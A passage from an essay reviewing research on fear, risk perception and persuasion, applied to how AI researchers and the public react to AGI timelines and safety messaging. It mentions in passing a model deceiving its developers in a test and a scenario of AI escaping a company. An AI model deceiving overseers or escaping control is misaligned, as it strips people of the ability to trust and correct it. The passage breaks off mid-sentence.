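*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein et al., 2001) argues that people respond to a risk in two ways. They judge how likely and how bad the outcome is, and they feel fear or dread as they think about it. The judgement affects the feeling, but so do other things, such as how soon the danger will come and how vividly the person can imagine it. When the two conflict, people often act on the feeling.

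The evidence on timing comes partly from experiments in which people waited for an electric shock that was equally certain however long the wait. In one that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, participants learned that they would receive a strong shock in 3, 6 or 12 minutes. Heart rates were lower in the 12-minute group than in the other two, which did not differ from each other. In a second, with waits of 1, 3 or 12 minutes, people with shorter waits had stronger physical reactions and reported more anxiety.

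Fear that grows as an event approaches can also change decisions. Ned Welch, one of the paper's authors, offered students $1 to tell a joke in front of their class the following week. When the day came, he let everyone reconsider. Six of the nine volunteers backed out, and none of the 49 who had refused changed their minds. In a follow-up study, some students watched two minutes of the horror film *The Shining* before deciding. Of those students, 6% agreed to tell a joke, compared with 33% of those who hadn't seen the clip.

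These samples were small, and a later project casts doubt on the explanation. Alempaki and colleagues tested more than 1,900 people and found that prompting them with a positive or negative experience had no systematic effect on risk-taking. Participants who felt better in general did take more risks, so the film may have worked by putting students in a worse mood, not by frightening them. This doesn't explain why volunteers who had seen no film backed out. A wait of a week is also very different from a wait of ten years, so these studies can't show how much more frightening AGI in 2029 is than AGI in 2039.

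Fear also seems to respond weakly to probability. In several shock experiments, the stated chance of a shock did not affect people's physical arousal unless it was zero. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee found a similar pattern in how much people said they would pay to avoid a bad outcome. Participants would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. They would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a brief, painful shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance.

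If people respond to AI risk as they do to the shock, a researcher whose probability of AGI by 2030 rises from 10% to 20% may feel much the same as before, though the change should matter a great deal to their plans. Someone who had thought AGI by 2030 impossible and now gives it a 1% chance might be badly shaken.

A related finding did not replicate, which is a reason for caution about this pattern. In another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When they had only a 1% chance of receiving their choice, 70% preferred the kiss. When they were certain to receive it, 35% did. Rottenstreich and Hsee's explanation was that emotion influences choices more when the outcome is uncertain. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated the experiment with 7,218 people and found a small difference in the opposite direction, with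 47% preferring the kiss when it was unlikely and 51% when it was certain. It didn't repeat the shock experiment, and dread may work differently from desire. Still, the shock result now has less support than it seemed to have in 2001.

### Why AI can be hard to fear

A danger is more frightening when people can picture it. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which people would pay more for flight insurance that covered death from terrorist acts than for insurance that covered death from any cause. The second policy also covers terrorist acts, but "any cause" does not bring a frightening scene to mind.

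Carlsmith found it hard to picture an AI catastrophe. When he thought about nuclear war he imagined charred cities, and when he thought about engineered diseases he imagined body bags, but for AI he could only come up with tiny robots, which he wasn't good at imagining. One night at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, he asked a passer-by in the kitchen how to picture AI killing everyone, and was told "whirling knives". He found the arguments strong enough that he worked on the problem for years, but at a gut level he still expected life to go on as normal. Some people he met were viscerally frightened, but many, like him, were not.

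Personal experience can narrow this gap. People who have been in a flood or an earthquake, or know someone who has, are more likely to buy insurance than others who think a future disaster is equally likely. Similarly, Carlsmith had expected language models to improve quickly, but part of him was still surprised when he first used one of the new models in 2023. He already had the relevant information but hadn't felt its force. Trevor Levin suggested calling this "noticing your non-confusion".

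Researchers who use the newest models every day might feel more urgency than colleagues who hold the same forecast but mostly read about the models. Familiarity could also reduce urgency. Carlsmith observes that when a machine does something that once sounded alarming, people see it happen in everyday circumstances, and it no longer seems like the thing they feared.

Temperament matters too. In a study that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, generally more anxious people made more cautious choices for themselves, but not for someone else. The urgency a researcher feels about an AI disaster might therefore depend on whether they think of it as happening to their own family or to humanity in general.

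Some of the difference between people may be imaginary. Loewenstein and colleagues asked 115 students to imagine discovering that their taxi driver was drunk. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated their own worry at 3.71 and that of the average student at 3.16. If these 115 were typical of their university, they must have underestimated other students' worry, overstated their own, or both. An AI researcher who thinks colleagues are strangely calm could be making the same mistake.

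### Liking a technology and judging its risks

People with the same forecast may also differ in whether they see advanced AI as good news. Paul Slovic and his colleagues use the term "affect heuristic" for judging something by an overall good or bad feeling about it instead of weighing its risks and benefits separately. Someone who likes nuclear power, for example, tends to rate its benefits as high and its risks as low, and someone who dislikes it tends to do the opposite. In reality, very risky technologies are often beneficial too, since society would otherwise have less reason to tolerate them.

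*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) tested this by giving people information about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology and seeing whether their view of the other changed. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated that experiment with 1,552 adults in the United States and Britain. Participants rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales, read a short text about each, and then rated them again.

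| What the text emphasised | Average change in the other rating |
|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit fell by 1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit rose by 0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk fell by 0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk fell by 0.14 (the theory predicts a rise) |

The main finding held up well in a much larger sample, except that learning a technology had few benefits did not make people think it riskier. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither they nor the original team showed that feelings caused the changes in judgment. Participants might instead have reasoned that a product with serious risks would be less useful overall.

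The heuristic could help explain why belief in AGI leads to opposite attitudes. In O'Donovan's survey, researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely both to name existential risk as their main concern and to want AI developed as quickly as possible. A researcher who enjoys working with AI might welcome a forecast of AGI by 2030, while one who already distrusts the technology might find it threatening. Moving the forecast to 2028 could make the first more excited and the second more afraid. However, the experiments tested members of the public on technologies that most of them knew only slightly, and specialists may be better at judging risks and benefits separately.

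### Does a nearer date make people think more concretely?

Some advocates of working on short timelines believe that people think better about a near-term problem because it is more concrete. Construal level theory seems to support them. Trope and Liberman (2003) argue in *Temporal Construal* that people picture distant events in terms of a few abstract features and near events in terms of practical details. For example, people may think of a wedding as a celebration of love when it is a year away, but think about what to wear and how to get there the day before. The theory predicts the same pattern for other kinds of psychological distance, including when events are physically distant, happen to people unlike oneself, or are unlikely.

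In the experiment that did most to establish the theory, Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 everyday activities either tomorrow or next year. For each activity, participants chose between a concrete and an abstract description. Locking a door, for example, could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". People who imagined next year chose the abstract description more often, a large difference of 0.92 standard deviations.

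Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, organised a repeat of this experiment with 2,941 participants, as part of a project covering 27 countries and regions. People who imagined next year gave more abstract answers than people who imagined tomorrow, but only by 0.08 standard deviations, with a margin of error from almost zero to 0.16. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person imagining next year would give more abstract answers than a random person imagining tomorrow about 52% of the time, compared with about 74% in the original experiment and 50% if timing had no effect. Changing an event's likelihood from 95% to 5% made no detectable difference to how abstract the answers were.

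*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a reply in defence of the theory, blames the weak results on inattentive participants, poor translations and confusing instructions. It also reports an effect of distance in time in a new experiment and in a reanalysis of some of the project's data. These faults could have hidden part of a real effect, but they can't explain the results of *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a separate attempt to repeat 20 randomly selected studies with 6,513 participants in total, in which 19 of the 20 failed to replicate. *Does Temporal Distance Influence Abstraction?* (Sánchez and colleagues, 2021), another large test, compared one day with one year and found an effect in the predicted direction, but much smaller than earlier studies had reported. Distance in time may well make thinking slightly more abstract, but probably not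 enough to account for how researchers plan their work.

The theory also concerns how abstractly people think about something, which is different from how urgent it feels. A person can think about next month's tax return in detail without feeling alarmed, or be terrified by the vague idea of extinction. Calderon and colleagues measured only which descriptions people chose, and their participants were mostly students, with an average age of 21.6.

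A better argument for working on near dates, which doesn't depend on the theory, is that researchers know more about the AI of 2028 than about the AI of 2045. They can make up for some of the missing information by describing a distant scenario in detail. Hobbhahn's plan for 2027 was concrete largely because he specified what the AI could do and what companies would need to have in place. He could have written a similar list for 2040, though with less confidence that it would fit the systems of that time.

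Concrete thinking can also mislead. The flight insurance study suggests that a detailed scenario can seem more important than a broader category that contains it. A vivid story in which AI escapes from a particular company in 2027 might lead researchers to focus on that route to disaster and neglect others that are harder to picture. Loewenstein and colleagues also cite research by Liberman and Trope in which, as an activity came closer, people gave more weight to practical matters and less to how desirable the activity was. A researcher with a near deadline might likewise choose the project that is easiest to finish over the one that matters most. Related experiments have replicated poorly, so this is only a possibility to watch for.

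### Does one worry displace another?

A person's sense of urgency about AI may also depend on what else they are worried about. Some psychologists hypothesize that people have a "finite pool of worry", so concern about one danger falls as concern about another rises. If so, a researcher preoccupied with war, money or a sick parent might accept a forecast of AGI by 2030 and hardly react. Expecting AGI sooner might also make people worry less about AI's present harms, such as biased decisions and surveillance.

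The surveys of AI researchers are a poor test of whether concern about AGI displaces other concerns. O'Donovan's team asked people to name their greatest concern, so anyone who named existential risk could not also name misinformation, even if both worried them equally. Zhang's team let researchers rate many issues separately, so someone could report worry about all of them. To test for displacement, a survey would have to follow the same people over time and check whether their ratings of other issues fall when their concern about AGI rises.

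A researcher can worry about both deception and bias in AI models, but if they spend 40 hours a week testing for deception, they can't spend those same hours testing for bias. A change in how people divide their work is therefore weak evidence that their feelings have changed.

### Should people who expect to worry later worry now?

Carlsmith's argument begins with a rule about probabilities. A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is:

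probability today = sum of (chance of each possible finding × probability after that finding)

Suppose a researcher thinks that next year's evidence is equally likely to leave them with a 60% or a 10% probability of an AI catastrophe. Their probability today should be 35% (0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10%). If they say 10%, they are ignoring their own belief that they have an even chance of finding good reasons to be much more worried.

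People can still predict which way their confidence will probably move. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open a newspaper. Their confidence will almost certainly rise to 100%, but it has a 1% chance of falling to 0%, so the average stays at 99%.

He then shows how a lack of feeling can lead someone to break the rule. Writing in 2023, he imagined a person who thinks there is an 80% chance that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their probability should already be 42% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%). But GPT-6 is far away and they feel no fear, so they guess that even a scary-smart model would raise their probability only to 20%, which gives them an overall figure of 18%.

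Such a person could agree to a bad bet. They might own a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens, and promise to sell it for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, because they expect to value it at only $20 by then. If the model does turn out that smart, they become frightened, value the ticket at $50, and have to sell it at a loss.

Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he published estimates of a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then. Together these imply a risk of about 8% if such AI is built (0.05/0.65). When he imagined facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be far more frightened than an 8% risk would justify. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

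The rule also limits how much a person can expect their worry to grow. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should see at most a 10% chance that their estimate will ever reach 10%. If they thought the chance was 20%, their estimate today would have to be at least 2% (0.2 × 10%). A sceptic who says 1% but suspects they will say 10% after the next impressive model should therefore raise their estimate now.

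Some increases in worry are predictable and reasonable. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys of AI researchers, suggested the example of a boat passenger who thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them. Their risk of death is therefore 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. The passenger will probably see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%. Similarly, someone who thinks AGI is likely but not certain by 2040, and probably safe, should expect to become slightly more worried as it approaches. But if their estimate of the danger jumps to 50% when AGI arrives on schedule, their earlier estimate was probably too low.

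The rule applies to the probability that AGI arrives by a fixed date, so a forecaster who expects every new model to raise their probability of AGI by 2030 should raise it now. It doesn't apply to the median date. A forecaster might give a 60% chance to AGI in 2028 and a 40% chance to AGI in 2050, and know that they will learn next year which is right. Their median today is 2028. Next year it will be either 2028 or 2050, with a probability-weighted average of about 2037. They should therefore expect their median to move later on average, so a median that drifts in one direction doesn't necessarily mean the forecaster has made a mistake.

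### When fear should change a forecast

No similar rule applies to fear. In the shock experiments, people became more frightened as the shock approached, even though they had known all along that it was coming. A researcher can put the risk from AI at 20% today, expect to put it at 20% in 2030, and correctly predict that they will be much more frightened by then. That prediction gives them no reason to change their estimate. The rule applies only if they expect the fear to change their estimate and would trust the new one.

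Carlsmith admits that whether to trust his future self's reaction is a matter of judgement. Someone with a fear of flying, for example, knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. He generally trusts his future self about AI because he will have seen more of it by then. He also thinks that if he meets very advanced AI and finds it less frightening than he expected, that would be evidence that he worries too much now.

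The research on fear is a reason to trust fear less than he does. If fear grows just because an event is near, some of the alarm people feel when AGI arrives will come from its nearness and not from new evidence of danger. To help distinguish the two, people can write down in advance which observations would justify a higher estimate of the danger, such as a model deceiving its developers in a realistic test, and how much higher it should be. If they later feel more afraid, they can check whether any of those things has happened.

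Carlsmith also warns against taking the arithmetic too seriously. People don't carry a complete set of future probabilities in their heads. Grace suggested to him that they may only be able to keep some of the evidence in mind at once, so their estimates swing from day to day depending on what they are considering. If an old estimate was wrong, Carlsmith thinks it is better to say "oops" and correct it than to stay near it for consistency.

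The rule offers little help to someone like the mayor in Ord's volcano example, who accepts a 20% chance of an eruption and carries on as usual. The mayor's probability may be exactly right, but the mayor lacks what Carlsmith calls realisation, which separates knowing that one will die someday from hearing it from a doctor with a scan. If researchers wait for that feeling, and fear of AI becomes strong only in the last year or two before advanced AI arrives, they will still have time to test existing models but not to finish projects that take ten years.

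### Fear, haste and careful work

Feeling the urgency earlier might get more people to act, but it could also make them think less carefully. Finucane and colleagues studied time pressure, one form of haste, in an experiment with 54 psychology students, who rated the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies. Half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, with an on-screen countdown and a beep when time ran out. The rest had no time limit.

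For a typical item, the correlation between students' risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. Students in a hurry seemed to rely more on a general feeling of like or dislike. The difference was smaller when the correlation was calculated within each student's own ratings (−0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it), and it fell just short of statistical significance. The larger replication by Efendic and colleagues did not include time pressure.

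A researcher who thinks AGI is three years away has far more than five seconds to consider a project, so this experiment is weak evidence on whether short timelines lead to worse research plans. It is more relevant to quick decisions, such as how to respond to an alarming new result on the day it appears.

Strong fear can also make people avoid information. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study in which visitors to a state fair watched films about smoking and lung cancer that were mildly, moderately or very frightening. The most frightened group cut down on smoking more than the others but were less willing to have an X-ray, which could have shown whether they were already ill. In AI safety, a frightened researcher might work harder on a favourite method and put off the test that could show it doesn't work.

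Carlsmith is wary of treating AI as an emergency. He cautions people against using up their resources in a rush to do everything they can, and points out that groups can amplify false emergencies and discourage clear thinking. He also regards staying motivated and avoiding depression as a separate skill from estimating the risk correctly. He doesn't think everyone should try to make the danger feel more vivid.

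Too little fear can also be harmful. In a card game that Loewenstein and colleagues discuss, players could draw from decks that paid $100 but sometimes brought very large losses, or from safer decks that paid $50. Healthy players began to show signs of stress before drawing from the risky decks, but patients with damage to the front of the brain did not. These patients returned to the risky decks sooner after a loss and often went bankrupt, although they understood the game and wanted to win.

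The patients, who felt less fear than the healthy players, did badly in the card game because the risky decks lost money on average. Loewenstein and colleagues note that if those decks had paid more in the long run, fear would have held the healthy players back and the patients would have come out ahead. A safety researcher can face either kind of choice. Fear of running out of time helps if it stops them from starting a ten-year project that is unlikely to matter, but it does harm if it stops them from starting one that was their best option despite the risk.

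## Does telling people that advanced AI is near make them support safety work?

Telling people that advanced AI is near seems to do little to increase their support for policies to deal with it. The most direct experiment found no reliable effect. Climate campaigners have tried for years to make the danger of climate change feel closer, and research on this approach has found mixed and mostly small effects. Messages that describe a specific harm and a remedy have done somewhat better. Nearly all of this evidence comes from members of the public, who can support safety work but rarely do it themselves.

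### An experiment with three dates

For *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three randomly assigned groups read a short text in which experts predicted that AI could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The text gave the date of this "transformative AI" as 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A control group received no date. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, rated their worry about losing work, and said whether they supported limits on automation, money for retraining and a universal basic income.

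In general, people who read an earlier date were no more worried about job loss or supportive of any of these policies than the others. Menon and Zhang also combined the three groups that had read a text. Together, these readers were more concerned about unemployment than the control group but had the same policy preferences.

*People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a summary from Menon's university, UC Merced, reports that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry on its own. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible than a warning of imminent disruption. The three texts may instead have had similar effects, with the 2060 result just passing the threshold for statistical significance and the others just missing it.

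The experiment was large enough to reliably detect a big effect but not a small one. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, a comparison of two groups that size would usually detect a difference of eight percentage points but often miss one of three or four.

### Did people believe the dates?

The texts may have failed because few readers believed them. According to UC Merced, people who read about rapid AI progress predicted automation somewhat sooner, but their views on when job losses would occur did not change meaningfully. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what a campaigner can achieve by announcing a date, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if people believed that date.

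Suppose a text convinces one reader in ten that advanced AI is near, and each of those readers becomes 20 percentage points more likely to support limits on automation. Average support would rise by only two points, which an experiment of this size would probably not detect, even though the belief had a large effect on the readers who adopted it.

Many people expect AI to advance more slowly than experts do, so their timelines could shorten. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The public's median answer was 2037, seven years later than the experts'. But Menon and Zhang describe Americans' beliefs about automation as "stubborn". Zhang's earlier paper, *No Rage Against Machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019), describes three experiments in which warnings about automation did not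 increase support for policies to prepare workers for it.

Even someone who expects AI to take their job in 2030 may oppose a basic income because they dislike welfare or distrust the government. Support for a policy can also rise without people becoming more afraid. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of their 1,041 British participants use generative AI. Those participants felt no more at risk than the others and liked the technology more, but they were more supportive of progressive social policy.

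Menon and Zhang's experiment is also only indirectly about AI safety. The warnings in its texts were about unemployment, not AI that escapes human control, and a person who rejects a basic income might still gladly fund research on deceptive models. A single short text is also a weak intervention compared with the months of reading and conversation that lead some people into the safety field.

### Making climate change feel closer

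*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviewed the evidence and found little support for the assumption, made by many climate campaigns, that people fail to act because the danger seems far away. Most people in opinion polls already thought climate change was happening now and nearby. Those who saw it as more distant did not necessarily do less about it, and making it seem closer did not reliably lead to more action.

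According to the psychologist Ben Newell in UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), the review covered 27 polls and 30 studies that tried to change how distant climate change seemed. In some of the studies, people watched videos about its effects either in their own area or far away, and the two groups had similar intentions to act. Some surveys found that people who thought of climate change as harming distant places were more willing to support action, perhaps because they were thinking about others who would suffer more than they would.

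A much larger experiment has since complicated this conclusion. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They measured belief in climate change and support for climate policy on scales from 0 to 100, and asked whether people would share climate information online. They also offered participants a tedious number-checking task and paid for a tree for each page completed.

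| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Change compared with control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer | +2.3 points |
| Support for climate policy | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | +2.6 points |
| Willingness to share information | Provoking negative emotions | +12.1 percentage points |
| Trees planted | None | No increase |

Vlasceanu and colleagues found that making climate change feel closer strengthened belief in it more than any other intervention they tested. It also raised policy support among people who already had at least a moderate belief in climate change, but it appeared to reduce the number of trees people planted. Fatigue may be part of the reason, since the interventions that reduced planting also took the longest to complete, but some of the negative effects remained after the team adjusted for completion time.

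*Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* interprets these results as support for making climate change feel closer, because writing to a future generation also reduces a kind of distance, between the writer and people not yet born. That is reasonable for the results on belief and policy, but it doesn't support the hope that a sense of nearness will lead people to do work that takes effort, which is the outcome that matters most for AI safety.

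Distance may matter more when the action takes little money or effort. A German experiment found that people were less willing to take such actions against climate change when its consequences were more distant (*Distance to climate change consequences reduces willingness to engage in low-cost mitigation actions*). However, the experiment varied how far away the victims were and who they were, not when the consequences would occur.

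People who are told that advanced AI is near may also need to see others supporting safety work before they do so themselves. *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change* describes an experiment by Soliman and colleagues in which neither a sense that the consequences were close in time nor a message about social norms encouraged sustainable behaviour on its own. Together, they increased people's intentions to behave sustainably and the sustainable behaviour they reported in the following weeks. If the same holds for AI, a forecast might affect researchers more when their colleagues are already taking up safety projects.

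Making a threat seem closer can also change what people base their decisions on without changing the decisions themselves. *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered* reports two experiments in which people who thought about climate change as close relied more on their fear when judging the risk and what to do about it, while those who thought about it as distant relied more on their scepticism. Telling people that advanced AI is near might therefore increase support for safety work among those who already fear AI, but have little effect on those who don't.

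Messages about when advanced AI will arrive could in principle have more effect than messages about climate change, but Menon and Zhang's results give no sign that they do. Participants in Vlasceanu's control group already averaged about 86 out of 100 for belief in climate change, so a message had little room to increase it. The public is less settled about when advanced AI will arrive.

### Fear and something to do about it

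Warnings that AI is near are often also meant to frighten, and psychologists have studied such "fear appeals" for decades, mostly in public health. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of experiments conducted between 1962 and 2014. These came from 127 research articles and included more than 27,000 people, according to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015). Co-author Dolores Albarracín concluded that fear appeals work in nearly all circumstances and that there were "no identifiable circumstances under which they backfire".

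This is more encouraging for campaigners than the climate research, but it doesn't show that frightened people act more than calm ones. As Albarracín explained in Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), the experiments compared people who saw more frightening material with people who saw less. She advised against relying on fear alone and thought that teaching people the skills to change their behaviour would usually work better.

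A message that frightens people can also give them what psychologists call self-efficacy, the belief that "I can do this", and response efficacy, the belief that "doing this will help". Tannenbaum noted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Do Scare Tactics Work?* that several earlier reviews had found fear appeals particularly effective when combined with messages about efficacy, though other reviews had found no effect or a negative one.

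The extended parallel process model, a theory of how people respond to threats, offers an explanation. As *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* describes it, people who see a serious threat try to control the danger if they believe they can reduce it. If they see no useful response, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, playing down the risk or rejecting the message.

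On this theory, "AGI could arrive by 2030" is a poor message by itself. It makes the threat seem greater but, by shortening the time available, may also make people less confident that anything will help. Adding "and here is a bill your representative will vote on next month" could make a large difference. Newell takes a similar view of climate change, preferring campaigns that build people's belief that their actions work over ones that remind them the danger is close.

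*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long-running dispute over whether fear appeals work. Critics such as Kok and colleagues argue that they trigger defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases. Fear appeals may also change attitudes without changing behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found larger effects on attitudes than on intentions. Only one article measured behaviour, and the fear appeal it tested made no difference to how many people had a tetanus vaccination.

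Vaccination is also a much easier request than AI safety work. A person can get a vaccine in an afternoon and knows that it will protect them. An engineer who moves into alignment research may spend years on it without finding out whether their work helped.

### Jobs, children and extinction

Talking about other harms might persuade people if a date doesn't. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should talk about AI's effects on jobs and children instead of human extinction. They think people avoid reminders of death and struggle to connect an AI takeover with their own lives. They also think people underestimate exponential growth, which makes forecasts like *AI 2027* feel unrealistic. Underestimating growth would help explain why Menon and Zhang's participants seemed to doubt the early dates.

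An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Respondents saw four messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, while those about existential risk did worst overall.

This method ranks messages against one another and doesn't measure how much any of them would change a person's mind, so even the top-ranked message might persuade few people. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work in advocacy and communications, also report a difficulty with their best theme, jobs. People in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely thought of the risk to their own job as a political matter, and they often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

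Nuclear weapons are a possible counterexample to Trippenbach and colleagues' argument. The 1983 film *The Day After* drew public attention to the danger of nuclear war, which, like an AI catastrophe, would be enormous and had never happened on that scale. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. There are no equivalent pictures or memories for AI, which is consistent with Carlsmith's difficulty in imagining how it might kill people.

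Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger experiment, with a control group, for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024, and had some of them read a fictional politician's statement about AI and automation. The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The optimistic version predicted growth and promised to promote the technology. A balanced version combined the two.

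In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. A short text can shift support for AI policy, at least when it describes a harm and offers a remedy. Battiston and colleagues didn't vary the remedy separately, so they can't show how much it contributed.

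Getting people to act was much harder. Almost 43% of all participants said they would sign one of three online petitions about AI, but only about 3% did. The balanced and optimistic statements reduced the share of people willing to sign by about three percentage points. Battiston and colleagues conclude that, overall, making AI a political issue shifts policy preferences but reduces mobilisation.

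Seeing AI do their own work may persuade people more than a general warning. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and colleagues in which workers watched a language model perform the most frequent core task of their occupation. This affected their support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for traditional redistribution. Such a demonstration doesn't rely on a forecast, because viewers can see what the system already does.

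### A talk about extinction at Harvard

Warnings about extinction can still work on an audience that chooses to hear them. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. A discussion of objections and audience questions followed the 13-minute talk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who took a survey both before and after the event.

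People estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because most people didn't change their answer. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. People who knew less about the subject were more likely to raise their risk estimates.

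| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Unchanged | Lowered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The experts' answers are the most relevant to AI researchers, but only ten people classified themselves as experts. If each had been as likely to move up as someone who had heard "a great deal", there would still have been about an 8% chance that none of the ten moved up (0.78¹⁰). The pattern may arise because people who know the arguments have already taken them into account. A researcher who has heard the case for short timelines many times may likewise be little affected by hearing it again.

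About 180 people attended, so half the audience is missing from the comparison, and those who disliked the talk may have been less likely to fill in the second survey. Some who did may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Without a control group, Kestin and Soares couldn't measure how much of the change came from the arguments. They also didn't ask when people expected advanced AI, so the audience could have become more worried without changing their timelines.

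Most people may already believe the problem deserves attention. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement about making extinction risk a global priority. Far fewer put AI ahead of their other concerns.

### Have events done more than forecasts?

People who expect advanced AI soon have also tended to expect public alarm soon. At the start of 2025, 421 people forecast what share of Americans would name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem by the end of the year. Half of the forecasters expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was 2%, while the actual share rose from about 0.4% to about 0.6%. A few forecasters had predicted more than 5%, partly because they expected concern about jobs and AI safety to surge.

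Asking people to name the country's most important problem can miss concern about AI, because people can worry about it without naming it. But the question is a fair measure of political priority, and by that standard a year of prominent predictions about AGI had changed very little.

The public has sometimes paid more attention to events than to warnings. Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through an open letter calling for a pause, a statement on extinction signed by leading researchers, and an international summit. Searches rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Searches show curiosity, not support for a policy, but the contrast is striking because the earlier warnings came from some of the best-known people in the field.

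Climate opinion offers a similar comparison. The share of Australians who were "very concerned" about climate change rose from 24% to 42% between 2018 and 2022, and Newell thinks the severe bushfires of 2019–20 were almost certainly part of the reason. That 18-point rise is much larger than the 2.3-point gain from the intervention that made climate change feel closer, although the two figures measure different things and much else happened in those four years.

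Seeing an impressive new AI system can change when people expect advanced AI, so it is hard to separate the effect of the system from the effect of the expected date. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports on a nationally representative American survey. Between 2021 and 2023, people came to see AI as more of a threat, became more supportive of banning technologies related to AI sentience, and expected sentient AI to arrive sooner. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 could have caused all three changes. Expecting sentient AI sooner might have contributed to the rise in support for bans, or the two might just have happened together.

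Pollsters could learn more by asking the same people every month when they expect advanced AI, what they fear and which policies they support. If support rose after a frightening incident even among people whose timelines hadn't changed, the incident itself would better explain the rise. If support rose mainly among people who now expected AI sooner, timelines would look more important.

### How to test AI researchers

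None of these experiments changed AI researchers' timelines and then recorded what they chose to work on. Field's small experiment came closest, but its texts differed in much more than the dates they gave, and it measured opinions rather than choices of work.

Researchers could respond more strongly than the public because many could move to a safety project within months, and research on fear appeals suggests that having something useful to do matters. They might also respond less, because they have their own views on how fast AI is improving, which a short text is unlikely to change. Trippenbach and colleagues remark that people already in the safety community are unusual in having responded to warnings of mortal danger, so their own experience is a poor guide to what would motivate other researchers.

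A good experiment would give researchers real forecasts to avoid deceiving them. One group could read an argument for AGI around 2030 and another an argument for 2050, in texts matched for length, tone and the amount of danger described. Half of each group would also receive a list of open safety projects with funding and a supervisor. This would show whether the forecast date has more effect when people have a way to act on it.

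The experimenters would ask for each researcher's timeline before and after they read the text. They would then record whether the researcher does something that takes real effort, such as applying for one of the projects, and check a year later what the researcher is working on. They should count new safety work separately from moves between safety projects.

Measuring timelines as well as choices would also help separate the effect of hearing a forecast from the effect of believing it:

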